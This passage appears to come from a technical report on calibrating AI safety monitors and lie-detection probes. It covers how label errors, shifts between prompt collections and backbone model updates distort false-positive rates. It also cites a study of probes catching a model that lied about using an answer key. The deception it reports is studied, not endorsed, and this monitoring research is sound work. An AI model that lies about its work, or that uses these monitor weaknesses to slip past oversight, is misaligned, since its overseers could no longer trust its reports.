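*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that wrong labels can make Tong and colleagues' threshold rule too strict, and derives a lower threshold that accounts for the labeling errors. But if we lower the threshold for every detector, we still can't tell which one misses the same cases as the judge.

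Correcting for the number of candidates doesn't fix this either. As in the earlier example of the automatic grader, a fresh test set with the same labelling errors would confirm the wrong choice. Checking the highest-scoring supposedly safe examples by hand would help more. With 300 examples and a 1 percent limit, checking the top ten might be enough, but we should do this for every detector so that none gains an unfair advantage.

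### Safe examples unlike those in use

Even with correct labels, a threshold gives the intended false-positive rate only on examples similar to those used to set it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set the thresholds of several monitors to flag 1 percent of 10,000 ordinary user prompts from one public collection of chats. The same thresholds flagged 2.0 to 3.6 percent of prompts from another collection. With 10,000 examples, the sampling error in the 1 percent rate is only about 0.1 percentage points, so most of the gap must come from a difference between the collections.

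The gap between the intended and actual false-positive rates can be much larger. *Telling FIBS* set thresholds that flagged 5 percent of 2,500 honest examples, then tested whether probes could detect when a model lied about relying on an answer key. On the larger models, one probe flagged 0 to 7 percent of honest answers and caught 53 to 97 percent of the lies. On Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, that probe and another flagged 20 to 97 percent of honest answers.

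Changing the underlying model can have the same effect. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) replaced the language model with an updated version but kept the probes for harmful prompts and their 1 percent thresholds unchanged. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, although the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. If an update raises all scores by the same amount, their order stays the same, but more safe prompts cross the threshold.

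In this case, the threshold is easy to correct. Shire and Kim reset it by rescoring stored harmless prompts with the new model, which restored the intended false-positive rate in all nine comparisons in the first part of their study. Recent traffic also works if unsafe cases are rare. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is unsafe, a threshold that flags 1 percent of all traffic has a false-positive rate between 0.9 and 1 percent.

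Resetting the threshold corrects only the rate of false alarms. We need new unsafe examples that resemble those that occur in deployment to find out how much deception the detector still catches, or whether another detector would now catch more.
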